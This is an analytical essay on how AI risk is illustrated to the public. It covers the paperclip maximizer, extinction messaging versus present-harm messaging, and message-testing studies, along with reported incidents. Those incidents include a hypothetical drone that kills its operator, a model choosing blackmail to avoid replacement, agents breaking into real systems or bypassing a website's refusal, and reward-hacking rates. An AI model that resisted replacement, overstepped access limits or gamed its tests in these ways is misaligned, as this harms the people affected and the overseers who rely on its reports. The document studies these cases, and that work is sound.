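An experiment could give one group the paperclip story four times, a second group the four scenarios in the table, and a third group four examples that differ in whether anyone chose the goal and in how many goals the system has. All three groups would then read about a new system, such as an assistant trained to be accurate that learned to hide its mistakes because answers without visible mistakes earned higher marks. Participants would say whether the new system had the same problem as the earlier examples, and why. If the argument for rotation is right, the third group should do best. If the objection to the four standard scenarios is right, the second group should do little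 better than the first. The researchers would also need to ask about concern separately.

### What rotation gives up

A familiar example saves time. "Paperclip maximizer" summarises an argument in two words for readers who know the term, and newcomers can look it up. It also gives critics and defenders a shared story, so they can at least tell which step of the argument they disagree about. If the example changed every week, each side would be arguing about a different scenario.

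A new example takes longer to explain. The paperclip story takes a sentence or two, while Urban's account of Turry runs to several hundred words. A speaker with five minutes and four examples has little more than a minute for each and no time to compare them. Each example also raises its own objections. People are more likely to believe statements they have heard before, and changing the example each time loses some of that effect. A speaker could, however, repeat the general claim in the same words while changing the illustrations.

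Yudkowsky defends the single goal on other grounds. In *Paperclip maximizer*, he and others define the machine as an agent that takes whatever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Nearly everything else follows from this definition. The machine will not change its goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. It will look for matter, energy and better technology, because they let it make more. One LessWrong writer used a similarly simple description to answer people who insisted that a truly intelligent machine would know right from wrong, asking them to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine a machine that examines every possible action and mechanically picks the one that produces the most paperclips.

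In a later social media post, Yudkowsky argued that the number of goals makes no difference to the result. A system with a single goal could value an outcome by the number of paperclips, $p$. One with several goals might also count staples, $s$, and giant mechanical clocks, $c$:

$$U_1 = p \qquad\qquad U_3 = 2p + 3s + 1000c$$

Suppose the system can make 100 paperclips without disturbing anyone, or 110 by demolishing a town, with the same number of staples and clocks either way. A system that follows $U_1$ compares 100 with 110 and demolishes the town. One that follows $U_3$ compares 200 with 220 and does the same. Neither formula includes the people who live there, so adding more objects to the list would not protect them. Yudkowsky compared critics who call the machine "monomaniacal" to people who accuse an engineer of denying relativity because the engineer left it out of a simple calculation.

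The calculation is sound, but it assumes that none of the added goals includes concern for people. Yudkowsky accepts that assumption because he thinks an uncontrolled AI, whether it has one goal or a thousand, has almost no chance of caring about a future full of happy beings who care about each other. People who expect systems trained on human writing to absorb some human concerns would disagree. They would say that a system with a hundred learned goals is more likely to care about people than a system with one, and that even a small weight on the town might be enough to save it. Yudkowsky's answer is that training on human text could greatly raise the chance of such concerns and still leave it very low.

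The paperclip maximizer cannot help resolve the disagreement over whether AI systems would become indifferent to people, because the story starts with a machine that already is. It illustrates well what a very capable, indifferent system would do. To show how a system might become indifferent, or why it might not, a writer needs an example about training that explains how the system gets its goal.

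## Present harms and extinction as examples

The stories of the paperclip maximizer, Turry and the cancer drug all end with most of humanity dead. Some critics object to that ending more than to the plots, because they think talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Others accept that extinction is possible but expect the public to act only on harms closer to their own lives. Still others worry that people who learn about AI from job losses or chatbots will misunderstand the largest danger.

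### The distraction argument

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. It compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

The best argument that extinction examples distract from present harms is that attention is limited. Newspapers and parliaments can cover only some issues, and people refused loans by a biased program need help now. A company that warns about a future superintelligence can also seem to be advertising its product and steering regulators away from what it already sells.

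In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticised the editorial for ignoring a basic rule of safety, which is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely disregard it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggested this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction. Price took no position on whether extinction will happen, but by this standard anyone who wants to set it aside would have to be extremely confident that it will not.

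One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a disaster. Price answered that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that those probabilities are too unreliable to use, so the disagreement is over whether an unreliable estimate of the chance of a huge loss should count. Price's rule is also about what scientists and governments should take seriously, not which example a journalist should open with.

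### What extinction headlines did to concern about present harms

If the distraction argument is right about individual readers, reading about extinction should make them less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this with the sets of five headlines described earlier. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, with no repeat participants.

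The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings. A dash means the experiment did not use that question and scale. An asterisk marks a change that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
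| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Significance of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest. A rise of 0.25 is about 6 per cent of the range of a scale from 1 to 5, and a rise of 0.31 is about 3 per cent of the range of a scale from 1 to 10. Someone could also think AI is more capable of causing extinction without thinking extinction is more likely.

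In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, rather than distracting readers from it. Perhaps readers who are told that AI is powerful enough to end humanity find it easier to believe that it can take jobs or spread lies.

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which the third did not reproduce. Judging from its reported p-value of 0.45, the third experiment's data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely. But half of the second sample was British and the third was entirely American, so the headlines may have affected the two publics differently.

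These results are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make readers much less concerned about present harms. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the two topics compete for limited space, because someone rating two dangers separately can raise both scores, while an editor with one front page has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank problems, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the separate ratings. Their analysis also does not test whether headlines about present harms make people less concerned about extinction.

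The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence that discussing extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. A survey of readers could not detect such a gap. Researchers would need to compare, for example, the share of grants and parliamentary hearings devoted to present harms before and after extinction became a prominent topic.

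### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Some people who take existential risk seriously think it makes a poor opening message. Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand regulation that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They therefore look for messages that mobilise people, which may differ from messages that inform them.

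Their 18 messages were split evenly among six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They ran their forced-choice test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, two months after the Raine lawsuit, to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and respondents more often picked the remaining three themes as least persuasive. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trump voters and the oldest respondents liked the weapons messages most.

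The simplest way to score a message in a test like this is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Every question produces one "most" and one "least" choice, so the choices cancel out across all the messages. Some messages must therefore score below zero and others above it, regardless of how many of the 18 would have moved people to act. Extinction's last place shows that people found it less compelling than jobs, but not whether it would have moved them to act.

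Focus groups raised doubt that even the winning theme would lead to action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job worries with politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The test also gives little evidence about which example to use within a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," performed so badly that removing it raises the theme's average to about zero. A different set of three extinction messages might likewise have changed the average for that theme. The messages within a theme also differed in tactic, with some stating a risk and others appealing to consensus or telling a story, so the test cannot separate the effect of the example from the effect of the tactic.

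### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, and acknowledge that they inferred them from other fields without testing them on AI.

One explanation Trippenbach and colleagues give for the weaker response to extinction messages is that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death by avoiding or rejecting the message. But their results fit this poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also threaten people with death, and they did better than the ones about extinction. The children's theme did very well, although it reminded focus groups of two teenagers who had died. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, which they attribute to many people then remembering the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be true, but the film is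 full of reminders of death, so their explanation makes familiarity the important factor.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of ever-faster AI progress seems unrealistic to them. This could help explain some reactions to *AI 2027*, but the message test did not vary how fast AI would improve. An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing this by telling people that AI capable of transforming society would arrive at dates between 2026 and 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views about government safety nets. People may not have believed the dates, or may have believed them but seen no reason to change their views on policy.

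The third explanation, that people respond to what touches their own lives, better fits the success of the messages about jobs and children. But the respondents most engaged by these messages were over 65 with grown-up children, and many have presumably retired. People without children ranked the messages about children second. The explanation still works if "their own lives" includes anyone they care about, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. A poll in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 56 per cent of Americans were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, while 79 per cent were concerned about young people finding fewer jobs because of it. The second question had no time limit, which probably explains part of the gap.

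A simpler possibility is that many people think other problems matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of the public agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction and 26 per cent disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36 per cent of that group, was that other priorities were more important, and climate change came up particularly often. This cannot rule out the first explanation, because people might not recognise or admit a fear of death in a survey.

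Even people who expect extinction seldom treat AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 American voters. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2 per cent did both, because 25 per cent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction therefore prioritised AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the difference could be larger or smaller. Making extinction seem more probable may do little by itself to make AI seem more important.

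### Message tests in 2026

A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 the lab had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and measured their willingness to act. The forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

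More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But the essay gives only the overall share, not which harm led people to sign. If the lab set the index so that the strongest harm scored 100, extinction's score of 14 means it had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm, but the index doesn't show how large either effect was. The lab wants campaigners to use its findings. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised at least three to five concerns and framings that would make people more willing to act.

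Extinction did worst both in the trial and in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, but a different theme did best in each. Rankings depend on which themes researchers include, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental one, so environmental harm could not have beaten jobs in their study. The two studies also covered different countries and measured different outcomes.

The essay supports its case by comparing two real-world campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, held in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a planned data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania. Signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest, and a campaign against one building can win in a way that a campaign about all of AI cannot. Still, the comparison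 suggests that people act more readily when the harm is local and the decision is still open.

Blue Rose Research pooled experiments on more than 1,000 short videos and found that those presenting AI as a struggle between workers and rich companies raised support for the Democrats more than videos on other topics. One sample video includes the unsourced claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. Such a video could win votes while leaving viewers with a badly mistaken forecast. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, tested statements by public figures on American voters and found that two of the most widely accepted presented AI as a threat to ordinary people's interests.

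Researchers have also tried putting both kinds of harm into one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script as they listened. The researchers expected people to accept warnings of catastrophe more readily if the script first acknowledged their present worries, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children.

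In the first round, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by quoting the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, the researchers replaced the quotations with an account of an OpenAI model that had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found the future dangers much more plausible. The incident may not fully explain the change, because the researchers also added an admission that the danger sounded like a Hollywood plot, and there was no control group.

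Participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants those policies may therefore not need to mention extinction. But the first round suggests that examples of present harms do not lead people to take catastrophe seriously unless something connects the two.

### When a present harm teaches the wrong danger

People who care most about extinction have a good reason to be wary of using present harms as examples. The public demands remedies for the danger it has in mind, and those remedies may not reduce the risk of extinction. Opponents of data centres object to noise, water use and higher power bills. A company could meet most of these objections by generating its own electricity and moving to an empty desert, but the AI it trained there would be just as capable. Job retraining and a tax on AI companies might help people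 who lose their jobs without making it harder for an AI system to escape human control.

Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that campaigns could stop at age limits for chatbots, which might calm the public without giving governments any new ability to oversee AI. They hope instead that anger over present harms will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. Their model is environmental policy, in which worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became a single cause, though they offer this as an analogy and not a prediction.

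The forum essay offers a more specific precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act, which went well beyond the case that prompted it. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Public discussion then moved from the content itself to the platform's design, and the government has since extended the Act to AI chatbots. But the Act spread from one kind of online harm to another, and extending concern to loss of control over AI would be a much bigger step. The essay also acknowledges that enormous public pressure over gun control in the United States failed to produce the federal law campaigners wanted.

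Some present harms have more in common with loss of control than others. The Raine case, which involved a chatbot trained to please, can illustrate on a small scale how a system might learn something its makers did not intend, while a data centre's water use involves no such mechanism. A writer who wants to explain loss of control through a present harm could therefore choose one where the story depends on how the system behaved and why. None of these studies tested whether readers would then apply the idea to more powerful systems.

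### What a representative set would contain

A writer who wants to avoid favouring either side might try to choose examples that reflect what experts worry about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

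For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. That threshold is far short of extinction. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were.

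The five risks with the highest average severity were:

- AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons (a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe)
- competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems (16.6 per cent)
- weapons and cyberattacks (21.0 per cent)
- concentration of power (18.0 per cent)
- false information (12.8 per cent).

The entries' severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order in the list means little. Few of them fit the usual division between present harms and extinction. People already use AI in cyberattacks, for example, and might one day use it to make a weapon that kills millions.

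Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to name three top concerns. The most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. If experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 per cent (3 out of 24). Concentration of power, dangerous capabilities, deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality came next, at 21 to 24 per cent each. Only three risks ranked in the top five both as top concerns and by severity. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity.

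A teacher with time for five examples would therefore choose different ones depending on the measure. Choosing by how often harms happen would give a third set, probably fraud, privacy violations and discrimination. Choosing by expected harm, which multiplies each harm's size by its probability, would depend heavily on the worst cases, on which the experts disagreed most. Suppose a substantial harm counts as 1 unit and a catastrophe as 1,000. An expert who gives the catastrophe a 5 per cent chance gets an expected harm of 50 units from it, while one who gives it 20 per cent gets 200. Even a certain substantial harm would add only 1 unit, so the two experts' totals could differ almost fourfold even if they agreed about everything short of catastrophe.

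The panel may not represent experts as a whole, either. Some members volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts rated severity only in their own areas, where they may also be more worried than usual. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters with good track records tend to expect extreme outcomes less than specialists do. A panel of forecasters might therefore give a teacher a set of examples with fewer catastrophes.

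## Thought experiments, staged tests and real incidents

A writer can illustrate any harm with an imagined case, a test that researchers staged, or a real incident that nobody planned. Two examples with the same plot can give readers very different evidence.

A thought experiment explores what would follow from a set of assumptions and can show that an outcome is coherent. The paperclip machine, for example, shows that great ability does not logically require sensible goals. In a staged test, researchers put a real system into an invented situation and record what it does, which can show that a behaviour occurs under those conditions. A real incident shows that something happened outside a test and had real consequences.

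It helps to split the probability of a harm into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harmful behaviour, if the situation arises})$$

A staged test estimates how likely the behaviour is in the situation the researchers chose, but not how often that situation arises. A real incident shows that the behaviour happens in practice, without establishing its frequency. A thought experiment doesn't measure how likely the behaviour is or how often the situation arises, though it can suggest which situations are worth testing.

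### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a London conference on air combat. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Hamilton described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, with a human operator having the final say over each strike. The operator sometimes said no, which cost the drone points, so it killed the operator. When the trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose points, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

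Suppose each site is worth 10 points, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids four strikes. A drone that obeys scores 60, and one that kills the operator scores 100. If the trainers deduct 200 points for killing the operator, that plan scores −100, but destroying the tower still scores 100. The story shows why punishing one bad action at a time may not work, since the drone still has the same reason to get rid of the veto.

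Hamilton's story also has a gap. Silencing the operator helps the drone only if it may fire when it hears nothing. If it needs approval for every strike, cutting itself off from the operator would leave it with no points. In Hamilton's account the operator both approves and forbids strikes, so it is unclear which rule applied, though anyone who had really run the simulation would have had to choose one.

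The society's summary made clear that the drone was simulated, though the section heading asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here. The trade publication Defence Connect, in *Skynet goes rogue*, reported the story as a test that had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, which said that the Air Force had trained a drone and that it had started attacking people. The word "simulation" appeared only in an attached screenshot. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) checked an Instagram video that did mention simulations, but added that the drone "had a mind of its own".

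On 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. He said that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, that the Air Force had never run it, and that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

That defence is partly right. The argument about points does not depend on a simulation, so it still holds after the correction. But people had shared the story because they thought it described something observed. An observation would have shown that a training process actually finds the trick, not just that the trick would earn more points.

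### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page safety report on a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Shibu (2025) reports in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* that when the model had to choose between accepting replacement and attempting blackmail, it chose blackmail 84 per cent of the time.

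The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reports that the model strongly preferred ethical actions, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when the researchers allowed it a wider range of actions. Belshaw's *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read* quotes Anthropic's statement that extreme actions such as blackmail were rare and hard to elicit, though more common than in earlier models, and did not seem to reflect how the model tends to behave in ordinary contexts.

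The BBC's headline did not mention that this was a test. Shibu's headline warned readers that the model would probably blackmail "you". Ynetnews' headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, replaced the fictional engineer with the people who had built the model. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, explained just under the headline that the test scenario was fictional, and the other three articles also described a test. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned of an incident, but not that it was a staged test.

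The 84 per cent figure applies only inside the scenario, so it does not show that a model "will likely blackmail you". If one deployment in a million gave a model such emails, a threat of replacement and no other way out, blackmail would occur in fewer than one deployment in a million. Nobody knows how often such situations arise. They could be much more common than that if companies let AI agents read all their email, though most real offices also give an agent more than two options.

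Test results also go out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that it had fixed the blackmail behaviour Claude showed in a 2025 experiment. Fortune (2026) covered the announcement and said that Claude had "blackmailed users" in the experiment, although it also explained that the victim was a fictional executive.

### Did the researchers rig the result?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and had left the model with blackmail as its only logical response.

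The researchers do not dispute that they revised the prompts. A forum discussion, *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, quotes one of them, Aengus Lynch, describing how he went through hundreds of prompts before Claude resorted to blackmail. Trying many prompts makes a striking result easier to find. If one prompt in a hundred would trigger blackmail, someone who tries 200 has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one.

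Lynch was then shocked to find that the same prompts produced blackmail in every other leading model. This makes it less likely that the team had found a quirk of Claude, because they had not tuned the prompts on the other models. Sacks's other objection remains, since every model faced the same narrow choice.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a broader criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. They compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read human traits into the animals and relied too heavily on anecdotes. One of their examples is a widely repeated story about OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it seldom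 mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, which the model could not do. They also point out that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster does not show how the actor behaves off stage.

Defenders of these tests accept that an anecdote cannot show how often a model misbehaves, but they say many of the tests are red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures before anyone else does. If a company claims that its model always follows its rules, one counterexample disproves the claim, even if the circumstances were odd.

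Rare failures are also hard to find by waiting for them. Suppose a model does something terrible in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. Testers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, while a product with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. So testers put the model under more pressure until it fails often enough to study. Carmakers crash cars into walls for much the same reason, and people don't take those tests as evidence of how often cars crash.

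But carmakers also have accident records, so they know roughly how often real drivers hit something. Developers have no comparable records of AI agents in situations like the one in the blackmail test. The lack of such records is a bigger problem for the test as a public example than the 200 revisions are.

### Tests that reached real systems

By 2026, writers who wanted an example of an AI system doing something its makers had not intended could choose from real cases. The case of the agent that deleted a company's records was one of four in which Claude models got into real systems during security exercises. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public software library that programmers use worldwide. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model concluded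 that it was working on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake.

Journalists had made the blackmail test sound like a real incident. These exercises did become real incidents, while Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed within six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) treated them as closer to operational failures and accepted that the models had believed their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that claim because it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness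 combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Someone who knows only the July account would recommend better network settings, whereas the September account also calls for changes to how companies train models. Retellings from the summer still reflect the July account. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments.

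The Australian case began with a research task, not a security exercise. On 18 June 2026, as part of an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, refused it some information. The agent found a way around the block. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI noticed the incident in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

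The Medicare case illustrates everyday risk better than the Claude cases, even though the damage was smaller. Anthropic considers its models' behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to attack anything, but the OpenAI agent in the Medicare case was only answering a research question.

People who hear that an AI "hacked Medicare" will probably picture medical records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) listed seven earlier Australian data breaches beside its story, including one at the prescription service MediSecure that exposed the information of about 12.9 million people. By the number of people affected, the Medicare breach hardly belongs on that list. It was news because no person had decided to break in. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident "utterly unacceptable" and its impact "relatively minor",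 which are compatible judgements. He also said that the agent's contact with three other official websites appeared normal, so a report that it had been "active on" four government sites would be accurate but misleading.

### Why an anecdote needs a rate

A newspaper report that an AI agent cheated on its task could be true of models that cheat at very different rates. The security company Gray Swan publishes a tracker of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the work. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

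A reporter could easily get the story from either. If a model cheats at rate $r$, the chance of seeing it cheat at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

Five attempts with Gemini 3.8 Flash would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one case, and 100 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would give about a 55 per cent chance. In 100 attempts with each model, the expected number of cases is about 63 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and fewer than one for GPT-6.2 Astra.

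The same problem affects headlines that cover several models at once. The Next Web's headline *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* is accurate for five models in the British government's security tests, but it would be equally accurate if each had cheated once or on every task. UK AISI, the institute that ran the tests, did not prompt the models to cheat. It treats its measured rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

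Even a low rate of cheating can matter. Gray Swan wants the rate very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent with 50 such opportunities a day and a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent would cheat about twice in a five-day week.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs on Gray Swan's tracker, but its figure is 11 per cent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The two tests present different temptations to cheat, so a reader needs to know the conditions as well as the number.

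The Claude incidents show how much the choice of denominator can matter.

| What the rate covers | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Security test runs reviewed for the July account | 6 of 141,006 | about 1 in 23,500 |
| All transcripts searched by September | 7 of about 481 million | about 1 in 69 million |
| Simulated replication, Claude Mythos 5 | – | about 80% |
| Simulated replication, two newer Claude models | – | about 30% |

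Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the July figures. In many of the 481 million transcripts in the later search, the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so a rate calculated over all of them makes the behaviour look almost impossible. The replications consist entirely of cases where the model had that opportunity. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. None of the four rows shows how often a model attacks a real system when someone has left the connection open by mistake, which would be the most useful figure.

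The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the same event. Companies that don't search or don't publish add no examples. After the blackmail headlines, Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other AI companies from being as open. If it did, the best-known examples would increasingly come from the few companies that still reported their failures, and the public could wrongly conclude that those companies' models were more dangerous than others.

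### Does it matter to audiences that a story is true?

The message tests that come closest to comparing real incidents with invented ones give conflicting hints about which change more minds. A real break-in seemed to make the Engagious script more convincing, but Ward's most compelling story was an invented one about a nerve agent.

The worst examples of AI risk will always be imaginary, because nobody can report an extinction, and real cases may look small beside them. A true story about file names on a statistics website shows that an AI system can ignore a refusal, but it gives little idea of what a disaster would be like. An invented story can describe the disaster without being evidence that a real system would ignore a refusal.

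Experts may respond differently again. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that the recent incidents and the public discussion of catastrophe had made the work feel more urgent and shifted its focus towards practical measurement. Mazeika already studied these failures, so this is weak evidence about people who had never thought about them.

The drone story would work well in an experiment because all its versions have the same plot. Researchers could tell one group that an officer had imagined it, another that it had happened in a simulation, and another that a real drone had killed a real person. A fourth group would hear that the killing was real and learn the next day that it was not. Each group would then rate how likely such an event is, how far they trust the source, and how seriously they take other warnings about AI.

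The fourth group matters most to anyone worried about exaggeration. If corrections work as they did in the trivia experiments, the drone claim would end up less credible than if nobody had made it. The trivia experiments cannot show whether the distrust would spread to Hamilton, or to warnings from people who had never mentioned drones.

Some spread of doubt would be reasonable. Someone who has seen one imagined attack reported as fact has good reason to check the next report more carefully, but has learned nothing new about whether a badly designed reward could lead a machine to attack its operator. The effect of a correction might also depend on whether it makes the story more or less alarming. Hamilton's correction made the story less alarming, while Anthropic's revision in September made its own models look worse, which could strengthen readers' trust in the company's account while weakening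 their trust in the models.

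## What introductory material does to readers' beliefs and engagement

People usually encounter an example of AI risk inside an article, talk or video, along with an argument, a speaker and a tone of voice. Researchers have nearly always tested these introductions whole, so their results show how much an introduction influences people but seldom which part of it does.

### How far people move

In 2024, AI Impacts, a project known for surveying AI researchers, ran four polls on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave the estimate again.

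After reading an argument, 65 per cent of people in the main round kept the same estimate, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The average estimate was already high, at about 24 per cent, and reading an argument raised it by 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had been equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, a split at least as uneven as this one (100 people to 75) would still have happened about 7 per cent of the time.

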